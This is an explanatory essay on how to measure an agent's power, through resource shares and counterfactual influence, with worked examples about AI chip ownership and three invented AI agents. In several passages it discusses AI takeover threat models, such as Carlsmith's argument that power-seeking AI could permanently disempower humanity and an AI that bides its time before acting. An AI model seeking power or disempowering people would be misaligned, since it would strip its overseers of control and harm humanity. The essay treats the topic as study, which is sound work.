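# Measuring the scope of an agent's power: resource share, reach and counterfactual influence

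## What is being measured: power, its scope and disempowerment

Power, in the most general sense, is the capacity to bring about or prevent effects that matter to people. Individuals, firms, states and AI systems all have it, but its extent varies widely. A landlord can raise the rent of a dozen tenants but has little say in anything else they do. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, it usually means to affect the American economy, but the effects spread around the world, as Baldwin points out in *Power and International Relations*, a survey of how political scientists treat power. The Federal Reserve's power therefore looks much closer to global than the landlord's, which is local, although it covers very little besides money.

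The scope of an agent's power is how local or global that power is, all things considered. Political scientists, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have built measures that bear on when power extends beyond one place or activity and becomes global. These measures give conflicting results, often because they are based on different ideas of what power is.

### Power-to and power-over

Power-to is the capacity to bring things about, while power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) cites Thomas Hobbes for a classic statement of power-to, in which a person's power is their present means to some future good. Its classic source for power-over is the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own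 will despite resistance.

The political scientist Robert Dahl explains power-over in *The Concept of Power* (1957) with two examples. In the first, he imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they were going to keep to the right anyway. In the second, a policeman in the middle of an intersection orders traffic to turn left or right, and the drivers obey. He does have power over them, because most would otherwise have gone straight ahead. The drivers do as ordered in both cases, so the difference in power depends on what they would have done without the order.

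Power-to needs no such second party, so someone who can build a house alone in the woods has it. Theorists have argued for decades about how power-to relates to power-over. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023) describes two camps. One holds that all social power reduces to power over others. The other holds that the basic notion is the power to effect outcomes, and that power-over is a case of it. A third group, which includes the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, thinks the word has two meanings and that merging them is a mistake.

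The second camp has a practical advantage for measurement. If getting a senator to change a vote is one more outcome that an agent can bring about, a single framework can cover influence over people as well as control of physical things and money. But this framework can obscure conflict. Steven Lukes, whose work on power shaped much of this debate, once rejected power-to because it hid the fact that people exercise power over other people. He later came to treat power as a capacity, but the worry still has force. An agent's power-to can grow a great deal with or without making other people less free, and counting the outcomes the agent can bring about doesn't distinguish the two cases.

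### What an agent has, what it could do and what it changes

Measures of power also differ in what they count, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between three possibilities.

An agent's resources are the easiest thing to count. Dahl uses "base of power" to mean all the resources an agent can draw on to affect others. A US president's base in dealing with a senator includes patronage, the veto, influence with voters and personal charm. But Dahl calls a base "inert, passive" until somebody exploits it, and whether it is useful depends on the task. A country that loses to a much weaker opponent may have used its resources badly, or, as Baldwin suggests in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, its resources may have been suited to a different kind of contest.

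One can instead measure power by what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a philosophical analysis of whether AI systems would tend to seek power, defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. In the simplest version, one position gives at least as much power as another if everything available from the second is also available from the first. For example, a traveller with a car and a rail pass can make every journey open to a traveller with only the car, and some others. An agent also gains power by becoming more reliable. If it could reach an outcome half the time and can now reach it nine times in ten, it has gained a distribution that it lacked.

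Finally, we can measure what an agent changes, which is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without the agent or its action. What would have happened is the baseline. In Dahl's example, the policeman changes the traffic but the man on the corner does not.

The same agent can score very differently on resource share, reach and counterfactual influence. A billionaire who never spends their fortune or uses it to threaten anyone has vast resources and could do a great deal, but changes almost nothing. Dahl thought that the changes an agent makes are what matter in the end. On his view, resources are of interest mostly as a clue to the responses an agent can evoke, and a researcher who could observe those responses directly would have little use for the clue. That seems right for a historian explaining why a bill passed, but it is less convincing for anyone worried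 about the future. An agent that is biding its time has changed very little so far, so a measure based on past effects will put its power near zero until it acts.

### The dimensions of scope

An agent's power can be wide or narrow in at least four ways.

Issue range is the set of different kinds of decision that the agent can affect. Baldwin's illustration is that Japan may have more influence on economic questions than on military ones, while the reverse may hold for North Korea. Population reach is the number and kind of people the agent can affect, and here Baldwin's example is Russia, whose influence covers fewer countries than the Soviet Union's did. (Dahl's name for issue range is "scope", and political scientists often call population reach "domain". From here on, scope keeps the wider sense given at the start, and a domain is an area of social life such as the economy, the military,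 government or the supply of information.)

The amount of influence is the probability of a response if the agent acts, minus its probability if the agent does not. Baldwin illustrates the "weight" of power by comparing a country that has a 30% chance of achieving its aims in trade talks with one that has a 90% chance. The second is more powerful, other things being equal, including each country's chance of achieving its aims without negotiating. This baseline is subtracted because if the second country had a 90% chance even without negotiating, its negotiators added nothing.

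Duration is how long the power, or its effects, will last. Baldwin's list of the main dimensions omits it and has costs and means instead. That may be reasonable for everyday politics, since elections and rivals tend to end a person's power or undo its effects. Writing on AI risk relies heavily on duration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which AI could end or permanently cripple civilisation, counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever getting it back.

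The four need not change together. A company that controlled every lift in the world could affect billions of people, but only in one small respect. A village tyrant might decide what two hundred people eat, whom they marry and when they sleep. Most people would probably hesitate to say which has power of greater scope, and they would be right to. Baldwin explains that purchasing power can be measured in money, whereas political power has no equivalent common measure for adding up its dimensions. Oberman (2026) encounters the same difficulty when comparing two individuals in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a mathematical study of AI systems that can only give advice. A wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor one who can go anywhere each have an advantage that the other lacks, so ranking them requires a further input, such as what the person in question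 wants.

Power that is narrow in every dimension is clearly local, and lasting power over most people in most kinds of decision is clearly global. Scoring the cases in between with a single number requires a judgment about how much each dimension counts.

### Three ways to be disempowered

Disempowerment is a loss of power, so the word is as ambiguous as "power" itself. Bales's philosophy paper *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* examines what would follow for people if AI systems acquired a great deal of power. It makes a useful distinction between three kinds of disempowerment, namely domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

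Domination is illegitimate power over people. The word "illegitimate" excludes cases like the honourable basketball coach, which Bales takes from the philosopher Amy Allen. The coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for the sake of their skills and careers. This is power-over, yet it would be odd to say that it disempowers the team. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of those under it. On this definition, domination requires only the ability to control people, so an enslaved person whose owner never gives an order is still dominated. Bales grants this but concentrates on active domination, where AI systems actually use illegitimate power over people, because merely potential domination would follow fairly quickly once such systems ran armies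 and economies.

Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things they find meaningful. This is a loss of power-to. Coercion can cause it, but people can be subject to another's power without being incapacitated. For example, a very rich AI system that hired people at decent wages would direct their labour but might leave them better able to live as they liked.

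Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of the influence it would otherwise have over the decisions that shape civilisation. The definition applies to humanity as a whole, not to individuals. If one human dictator ruled the world, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be steering civilisation, even though almost every individual would have lost their say. Bales mentions such a seizure of power, by a group of people using AI, as a separate route to disempowerment and sets it aside. Bales also excludes AI systems that steer civilisation by shaping what people believe and prefer, but notes that they raise similar issues.

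Disenfranchisement and incapacitation can occur separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that people might remain numerous and materially prosperous yet permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. That would be disenfranchisement with little or no incapacitation. A severe famine could incapacitate people with little or no loss of influence.

Other authors define disempowerment differently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, considers a single user at a time. It uses "situational disempowerment" to mean that the user's picture of reality becomes distorted, or that their value judgments or actions stop being authentically their own. The definition does not include lost capacities. A user who forgets how to write a letter unaided is not disempowered in this sense, so long as they can still see the world accurately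 and act on their values. This definition suits the evidence, because privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single chat transcripts, which show little of what a user could do outside the chat. It would be a poor guide to incapacitation, which is defined by lost capacity.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticises the related literature on "loss of control" for rarely explaining what control is, and defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense depends on who holds it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, if there is enough disruption. Measuring how powerful an AI system has become is therefore different from measuring what people have lost, and Oberman uses a separate measure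 for each. The person's power is what they can still secure for themselves whatever the adviser says. The adviser's power is how far it can move the world from the course the person would have taken by default, which rightly includes its capacity to wreck things.

### Power in the argument about AI risk

Much of the writing on AI risk uses a looser notion of power from Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Its working definition of power is roughly anything that would be useful in a given environment to many different agents, whatever their goals. Examples include money, energy and computing technology. Carlsmith refers readers to work by Alexander Turner and co-authors for a more formal version.

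If power helps with nearly any objective, a system that plans ahead has a reason to acquire it almost regardless of its goal. Carlsmith builds a six-step argument on this idea. The fifth step is that power-seeking by AI systems grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021, and at more than 10% a year later.

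This definition leaves the scope of power largely open, since "a given environment" could be one stock exchange or the whole planet. As Bales observes, it also describes power-to, meaning what an agent can achieve, rather than whom it has power over. Showing that AI systems have gained power therefore does not by itself show that people have lost it, because whether one party's gain must be another's loss depends on the kind of power involved.

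### Three invented agents

Definitions this abstract are hard to compare without examples. The three agents below are invented, and their numbers are round for convenience.

The Investor is an AI system that holds 8% of the world's financial assets, all in minority stakes. It can buy, sell and collect its returns, but its stakes carry no votes on who runs a company or what the company does.

The Operator owns nothing, but it runs the payment clearing system used by 400 million people. This system calculates what banks owe one another after their customers pay for things. The Operator can only run the system or halt it.

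The Adviser also owns nothing and has no authority to give orders. It advises most senior officials in 100 countries. The officials take a given measure 90% of the time when the Adviser recommends it, and would take it 70% of the time without the recommendation.

The Investor has many resources, the Operator is important because of what it could do, and the figures for the Adviser describe what it changes. Each of the three gets a score on every measure below.

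## Share of resources

An agent's resource share is the fraction of a resource that it holds, such as 8% of the world's financial assets or a quarter of the world's warships. This is usually the easiest measure of power to calculate, because governments and companies publish many of the figures and it doesn't require estimating what would have happened without the agent.

To build such a measure, an analyst has to choose the resources, choose a total to divide each one by, give each a weight, and add up the results. If an agent holds x₁ of one resource out of a total of X₁, and x₂ of another out of a total of X₂, its overall share is

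w₁(x₁/X₁) + w₂(x₂/X₂) + …

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to one.

The total can be the world's whole stock of something, the amount that people produce or buy in a year, or only the part that is for sale. This choice can change the share. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news report on a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, the United States accounts for 72% of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022, but 78% of the computing power acquired worldwide in the first half of 2026.

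An agent's share of one year's purchases is often a poor guide to its share of the total stock. Miners add only a percent or two to the world's gold each year, so a country could buy all the new gold and still hold very little of the total. A year's purchases are a better guide for AI chips because the stock is growing so fast. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so roughly 70% of it is less than a year old at any time. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives a lower figure for growth in quarterly sales since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate holds, the share of capacity less than a year old will fall towards 60%, but a buyer who dominates the market for two years will still own most of the stock.

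Dividing an agent's holdings by only the assets that are for sale makes sense when agents are bidding against each other. If the owners of half the world's financial assets would never sell them, and the Investor's holdings are all in the other half, then its 8% of the total is 16% of what anyone can buy.

An agent's share of a resource depends on how the units are weighted. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on less capable chips and faces export controls. The 10% figure is more useful for estimating how large a model China could train.

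### The Composite Index of National Capability

The most widely used resource share for states is the Composite Index of National Capability. It comes from Correlates of War, an academic project that collects data on conflict between states. The project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers every year from 1816 to 2022. The index has six components: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. To score a state in a given year, the researchers calculate its share of the total across all states for each component, then average the six shares.

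Averaging gives each component a weight of one sixth, which is a substantial judgment. A country gains about 1.7 points on the index by raising its share of either world steel production or world military spending by ten percentage points. City residents count twice, in the urban population and in the total population. Finance, software and scientific skill count only to the extent that they affect one of the six components. Steel production was a sensible indicator of the capacity to wage war in 1943, but giving it a sixth of the weight is harder to defend in 2022. Correlates of War also warns that each component has peculiarities that limit comparisons across time.

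An early version of the data gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of 1.004 million. Correcting this typing error roughly halved Russia's score, from 0.11 to 0.05. Since the score is an average of six shares, a drop of 0.06 means that Russia's share of the world's soldiers must have fallen by about 6 × 0.06, or 0.36. The error must also have slightly lowered every other country's score, because it inflated the world total.

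Most errors have much smaller effects. When the project corrected several decades of population and energy figures for Singapore, most countries' scores changed only in the fourth decimal place. The index is fairly robust as a description of the whole system, but a single wrong figure for a large state can still badly distort that state's score.

### Gross and net resources

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley objects that totals such as GDP or the six components don't subtract what it costs to run and protect a large country. A billion poor farmers raise a country's score, but they eat most of what they grow, and their government has to police and defend them. Beckley argues that power depends on what is left over after these costs.

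Nobody publishes a figure for what is left over, so Beckley uses GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a stand-in. For example, a country of a billion people with a GDP of $10 trillion has $10,000 per head, and a country of 100 million people with a GDP of $5 trillion has $50,000 per head. By GDP, the larger country is twice as powerful. On Beckley's measure (in trillions of dollars times thousands of dollars per head), it scores 10 × 10 = 100, while the smaller country scores 5 × 50 = 250.

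Beckley tested the idea on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past two centuries, and found that net measures predicted the outcomes more accurately than gross ones. This favours net measures, since such indices are mainly used to explain who wins. Pomeroy and Beckley (2019) continued the argument in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as the original article.

But the formula is only a rough proxy for costs, and it gives strange results when countries merge. If the two imaginary countries merged, the union would have a GDP of $15 trillion and 1.1 billion people, or about $13,600 each. It would score about 205, which is less than the smaller country scored alone. If the union left every existing arrangement in place, it is hard to see what ability anyone would have lost, although a defender could say that the rich country has taken on a billion people to feed and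 police.

Any test based on wars is also limited, because it shows only which resources help to win wars, and power has other uses.

### Turning resources into power

The United States had far more of nearly every resource than North Vietnam and still lost the war. Baldwin calls such a result "the paradox of unrealized power". He argues that resources useful in one kind of contest may be of little use in another, just as an excellent bridge hand may be weak in poker. Some analysts instead blame bad luck, incompetence or a lack of will.

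Blaming defeats on a lack of will makes a resource index much less informative, because no outcome can then count against it. If the side with more resources wins, the index was right, and if that side loses, it must not have tried hard enough. In *Power analysis*, a set of encyclopedia entries on power in international relations, Guzzini (2010) makes this criticism of attempts to explain away the American defeat.

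On Baldwin's view, something counts as a power resource only once we specify who is trying to get whom to do what. Nuclear bombers may help to deter a nuclear attack, but they were no help in rescuing the *Pueblo* at short notice when North Korea seized the American ship in 1968. Oil and uranium gave nobody power before people had a use for them. A resource can even be a handicap. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with a nuclear strike would be sure to lose. The target's wishes matter too. Guzzini, explaining Baldwin's approach, gives the example of pointing a gun at someone who wants to die. The threat gives the gunman no power, because it works only if the victim wants to live.

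All of this would matter less if agents could easily swap one resource for another. Economists call goods fungible when one unit can freely replace another, and money makes most economic resources close to fungible. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a country that can deter a nuclear attack has no similar way to exchange that ability for leadership of the developing world. No other political resource is nearly as fungible as money, though Baldwin accepts that some are more widely useful than others, and expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to rank high.

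Guzzini points out that an index that adds up different resources makes sense only if the resources can stand in for one another, or if a single kind of contest matters so much that we can ignore the rest. Realists, the school of international relations that puts most weight on the balance of power, have replied that diplomats compare countries' power all the time. Guzzini answers that such rankings are conventions that hold only as long as people agree on them, whereas a price is what a buyer actually pays.

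Because Baldwin's approach requires a named task and target for every judgment about power, it may produce a long list of special cases and no general predictions. Baldwin thinks this danger is smaller than it looks, because analysts can define tasks as broadly as they need to and ignore the unlikely ones. It also helps to know the task before assessing resources, since nobody can say whether an architect has enough materials without knowing whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral. This seems right, and it suggests that a resource share is more trustworthy the more closely it fits a particular task. A share of AI chips is decent evidence about who can train the largest models but much weaker evidence about who can win an election.

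An agent also gives something up when it uses its resources. In an earlier article, *Inter-nation influence revisited*, Baldwin takes up the economist John Harsanyi's point that a description of power should include what the powerful side has to give up. Few people would call American policy in Vietnam a success if it had worked but led to anarchy at home. Beckley's measure is meant to subtract the resources needed to keep a country going, but it doesn't subtract what the country gives up by using its resources, which varies from one task to the next.

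Some philosophers think that measuring power by counting resources is a category mistake. Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), argues that power is an ability and that resources are only its vehicle, meaning whatever underlies the ability and makes it possible. A car's engine is the vehicle of its ability to go fast, but it isn't the ability itself, since the same engine would give a heavier car a lower top speed.

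The political theorist Keith Dowding replies that this is true only of resources that we count in isolation. We can instead describe resources relationally, by what they allow one agent to offer, threaten or reveal to another. A gun is then a resource against someone who wants to live but not against someone who doesn't. This description includes the facts that turn an object into an ability, so it avoids confusing the two. I think most readers would agree that the reply succeeds, but it loses what made resource shares attractive, because there is no world total of relational resources to divide by.

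### Who owns AI chips and who uses them

Computing power is probably the best resource to use when measuring shares in AI, since developers need it both to train models and to run them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares different chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. It divides each chip's peak number of basic operations per second by the H100's. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China and assign ownership without strict legal criteria. More importantly, chips that an AI developer rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's.

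An AI developer's share of computing hardware can depend heavily on whether we count what it owns or what it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts use. Its central estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, are about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may well have been ahead of OpenAI.

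Calculating OpenAI's share from its figure requires a total, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives several. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install, so probably between 12 and 16 million were in operation. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's models for their own customers, and counting this as OpenAI's use might raise its figure by 25%. The table shows how these choices change OpenAI's share.

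| What counts as OpenAI's | Total | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | Any | Close to 0% |
| Chips it uses | 20 million sold | 9% |
| Chips it uses | 16 million running | 11% |
| Chips it uses, plus cloud companies' chips running its models | 16 million running | 14% |
| Chips it uses | 12 million running | 15% |

The difference between owning and using resources is far larger than any of the others. Which is the better guide to power depends on the task, as Baldwin would expect. OpenAI decides what to train on the chips it rents, so use is the better guide to who shapes the next generation of models. In a dispute between a developer and its cloud provider, ownership matters more, because the provider may be able to refuse to renew the contract. Shares of use can also change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic raised its share of use, but not its share of ownership, by agreeing to rent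 the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another.

All these figures are for companies. To apply the measure to an AI system, we need to separate what the system owns, what it manages and what it only uses. A system that owned chips could sell them or deny them to everyone else. A system that managed chips could decide which jobs to run, within limits the owner set and could change. Most AI systems only use chips, by running on them. A chatbot may use a vast number of chips to answer hundreds of millions of people and have no control over any of those chips, so we shouldn't credit it with its developer's share.

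Managing a resource can become close to owning it. If a system allocated a company's computing power for years and nobody checked its decisions, the owner's control might be mainly formal. A reasonable test is whether somebody else could take the resource back, and how quickly. By this test, if the Investor's 8% of the world's financial assets belonged to clients who could withdraw their money tomorrow, the clients would hold most of the power that comes with those assets.

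### Rising shares in a growing world

An agent's share of a resource can rise while everyone else's holdings also grow. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled. OpenAI's share of all the chips ever sold therefore rose from about 6% to about 9%, but everyone else's computing power also nearly tripled, from about 6.3 million to about 18.3 million H100-equivalents.

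An agent whose resources grow faster than the total can quickly gain a large share. Epoch AI imagines two companies that together hold 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they have little left to gain from others, so they can grow only about as fast as the total.

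The same thing could happen to people and AI systems across a whole economy. Sytsma (2025) models two extreme futures in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND. In "Tool World", AI only assists human workers and researchers. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace them, and the number of agents grows as society invests in computing hardware. Agent World's economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average than Tool World's, and is three to four times as large by 2045. In simulations where AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, the growth advantage exceeds 15 percentage points a year by 2045, whereas a share of 10% to 50% makes only a marginal difference.

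The 90% is a share of the work, and doesn't measure how much AI systems hold. People might own every one of those agents and collect all the income. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and doesn't model how income or wealth is distributed, so readers can learn from the report about how large the total might become, but not about who would have it.

Suppose, for illustration, that people would hold all 100 units of wealth in Tool World, and that Agent World has 360 units, of which AI systems hold half. People then have 180 units in Agent World, 80% more than in Tool World, but their share is 50% instead of 100%. Whether they have lost power depends on what they need the wealth for. If they want food, medicine or anything else that factories can make more of, the amount they hold matters more than their share, and they are better off.

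Shares matter when one side's gain is the other's loss, most clearly in conflict. In a simple model of contests associated with the economist Gordon Tullock, a side that commits *a* units against an opponent's *b* units wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Growth therefore helps a side only if it raises that side's share. If people and AI systems each committed 180 units, they would have an even chance of winning, and the chance would still be even if both committed ten times as much.

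Bidding for scarce goods works similarly. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. A university that raised its computing budget by 20% over that period would have ended up with about 8% fewer hours. Nobody took anything from the university, but others could pay more. If AI systems came to hold most of the world's wealth, people might face the same problem with land, energy and other scarce goods, even if they were richer than anyone is today.

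### Scoring the three agents

The Investor comes first on this measure, with 8% of the world's financial assets. The Operator and the Adviser own nothing, so they score zero. On a broader index, the Investor would score lower but still come first. For example, if financial assets were one of four equally weighted resources and the Investor had none of the other three, it would score 2%.

The Investor's lead is partly genuine, because money is easier to exchange for other things than any other resource is. However, the Investor's stakes give it no votes in the companies it has invested in.

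The two zeros are much less convincing. The Operator scores zero because somebody else owns the payment system it runs, yet it can halt payments for 400 million people. The Adviser's score counts only resources with a known total. Information and a good reputation are on Baldwin's list of the most widely useful resources, and the Adviser presumably has plenty of both. But nobody knows the world's total stock of trust, so the Adviser's share of it is left out.

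## Counterfactual influence: what would have happened otherwise

Counterfactual measures estimate how much difference an agent's actions make, regardless of what the agent owns, so the Operator and the Adviser can score above zero. Dahl developed the best-known of these measures from his contrast between a man who "commands" drivers to keep right, as they already do, and a policeman who diverts them.

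### Dahl's formula

Write p₁ for the probability of a response if the agent acts, and p₂ for its probability if the agent doesn't. The amount of influence is then

M = p₁ − p₂

For the man on the corner, p₁ and p₂ are both close to 1, so M is close to zero. If 95% of drivers turn left when the policeman tells them to, and 5% would have turned left anyway, his M is 0.9.

Dahl's example is a student called Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the teacher politely suggests the book, the chance stays the same, so M = 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. If the teacher threatens to fail Jones for not reading it, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M therefore describes a particular action and can differ widely between two actions by the same teacher.

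M is negative when the action makes the response less likely. Dahl imagines a son who would have stayed home on Saturday to mow the lawn, but who always goes swimming if his father asks him to stay, so the father's M is −1. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, points out that anyone who expects this kind of spite can exploit it by ordering the opposite of what they want. The father could get his lawn mown by telling his son to go swimming.

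Dahl adds that the agent must act before the others respond, and that some connection must exist between them. The first condition can change who seems to be in charge. In one example, a company's top officials comply with every new policy its president announces, but the head of sales turns out to have proposed each one to the president beforehand.

The result also depends on what counts as a response. Riker describes three people who have equal chances to influence an outcome but no chance to influence each other. M is zero for every pair, which makes all three look powerless. An analyst can avoid this by treating the outcome as the response, for example by measuring how much a senator's efforts change the probability that a bill passes.

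### Agents that pick the winning side

Suppose a senator always works out how the majority will vote and votes the same way. The senator is then on the winning side of every vote. Dahl calls such a senator a chameleon, or a satellite if the senator copies one powerful colleague.

The problem arose when he and two colleagues tried to rank real senators by influence. They had records of votes but not of what senators did beforehand, so they could not tell when a senator had done nothing. One way around this is to add a senator's influence when working for a bill to their influence when working against it. If the bill passes with probability p₁ when the senator works for it, p₂ when they work against it and p₃ when they do nothing, the sum is (p₁ − p₃) + (p₃ − p₂) = p₁ − p₂. The unknown p₃ cancels out, but a chameleon then gets the maximum score of 1 despite having no effect on whether the bill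 passes.

Dahl's solution is to count a chameleon, a senator who guesses which side will win and joins it, as doing nothing. Identifying a chameleon requires someone to have watched the senators before the vote. Checking how long before the vote a senator announced a position isn't enough, because a good guesser can announce one weeks early.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) explains a more general repair, which is to intervene in a causal model. The model has an equation for each variable, showing how it depends on the others. To intervene on a variable, the analyst deletes its equation, sets the variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. In the chameleon's case, the analyst deletes the equation that makes the senator's vote follow the expected majority and sets the vote to "no". The bill still passes (unless the majority was a single vote), so the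 senator's influence is about zero.

M is much more trustworthy when p₁ and p₂ come from interventions like this, or from experiments, than when they come from records of who agreed with whom. But an answer from a model is only as accurate as the model. Halpern accepts that people may disagree about which model is right, and sees this as an advantage because they are then arguing about how the world works.

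### Two causes that are each enough

Intervening does not help when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. In one of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a lit match there. Either alone would have started the fire. If we remove the match, the forest still burns, so the arsonist's M is 1 − 1 = 0. The lightning's M is zero for the same reason. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it arises whenever two agents can each secure the same result, as when two countries would both veto the same resolution.

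One repair is to count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent. If the smallest number of changes is N, the agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). The arsonist scores 1/2, because removing the lightning is enough to make the fire depend on the match. When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, each supporter scores 1/6, because five others would have to switch before the result depended on a single vote. In a 6–5 win, each of the six supporters scores 1. Those scores add up to six, so they aren't shares of one total responsibility.

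Another fix is to average M over what the others might do. If lightning strikes on one dry day in ten, the arsonist's M is 1 on nine days and 0 on the tenth, an average of 0.9. This seems better for measuring power, which depends on what an agent can usually expect to achieve, not on one day's coincidence.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) averages over the other agent's choices in a case where two self-driving cars approach an icy junction. Neither car brakes, which guarantees a crash. If they had braked, the first car's brakes would have failed to stop it 20% of the time, and the second car's 60% of the time.

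By not braking, the first car raised the probability of a crash from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.8, given that the second car didn't brake either. If the second car had braked, the probability would have risen from 0.12 to 0.6, an increase of 0.48. The average increase is 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car only 0.24, because its brakes were less likely to have prevented the crash. With more agents, the average covers every possible coalition. The method weights the two cases equally, however likely the other car was to brake, so it is better for dividing responsibility after a crash than for predicting how much influence a car will have.

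### Obedience before any order

A mayor wants to tax local factories but drops the plan because she expects the owner of the largest one to fight it. The owner never hears about the plan. The mayor would have dropped it whether or not the owner objected, so the owner's M is zero. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions, a name that appears in a chapter title in Friedrich's *Man and His Government* (1963).

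Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objects that Dahl's conditions exclude such cases by requiring the powerful party to do something. This is a serious gap, because the most feared agents rarely need to act, and M could therefore be lowest for them.

One way to fill the gap is to vary what the owner wants instead of what the owner does. If the mayor would have gone ahead with the tax had the owner liked it, the owner's wishes made the difference. If the mayor misjudged the owner, who would not have minded the tax, then the mayor's fear of the owner changed the policy, but the owner's actual wishes did not control it.

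Another way is to measure what the agent could do as well as what it does. The psychologist Dorwin Cartwright, whose definition Riker compares with Dahl's, bases an agent's power on the strongest act it could perform at the time. Jones's teacher would then score 0.98 even without threatening anyone. This measure also counts the power of an agent that is waiting to act. But somebody has to estimate the effects of acts that nobody has seen, some of which the agent might never choose.

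### Effects that nobody intended

M does not depend on the agent's intentions. Suppose a television pundit's remarks about a company raise the probability of a sharp move in its share price from 10% to 60%, but nobody, including the pundit, can predict whether the price will rise or fall. The pundit's M for a sharp move is 0.5, but the pundit cannot make the price go up.

Many definitions of power exclude unintended influence. Who Rules America's *Studying Power*, an introduction to power research, starts from the philosopher Bertrand Russell's view that power is the ability to produce intended effects. The sociologist Dennis Wrong later required the effects to be intended and foreseen, to exclude accidental success.

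Whether to count unintended effects depends on the purpose of the measurement. They matter when assessing harm, since an AI system could do enormous damage by mistake, but they are poor evidence that an agent can steer events. A simple test is whether the agent could have produced the opposite effect if it had wanted to. The policeman could have sent the traffic right instead of left, but the pundit could not have chosen which way the price moved.

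### Choosing the baseline

To calculate p₂, an analyst has to decide what would happen without the action, and there are several reasonable answers. Medical researchers face the same problem, because they can compare a new drug with no treatment or with the best existing drug. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) points out that the definition of a treatment effect doesn't specify which comparison to make, so the person asking the question has to choose.

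Researchers who want AI systems to avoid unnecessary side effects have considered some possible baselines for comparison. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) distinguishes the world as it was when the agent started, as it would be if the agent had never acted, and as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. *Low impact agency* (2023) has a similar list, which includes a world where the agent does nothing from now on.

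These baselines can give opposite results. The table applies three of them to the Operator, which ordinarily keeps payments flowing, so p₁ is close to 1 in every row.

| Baseline | What happens to payments | M for keeping payments flowing |
|---|---|---|
| The Operator never existed | Banks use another system that they built years ago | About 0 |
| The Operator does nothing from tonight | Payments stop | About 1 |
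| The next-best operator runs the system | Payments continue | About 0 |

Writers on career choice often use the next-best agent as the baseline. An EA Forum page on replaceability describes a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would probably have taken the job otherwise. If that surgeon would have saved 95 of the patients, the first surgeon's counterfactual influence is five lives saved.

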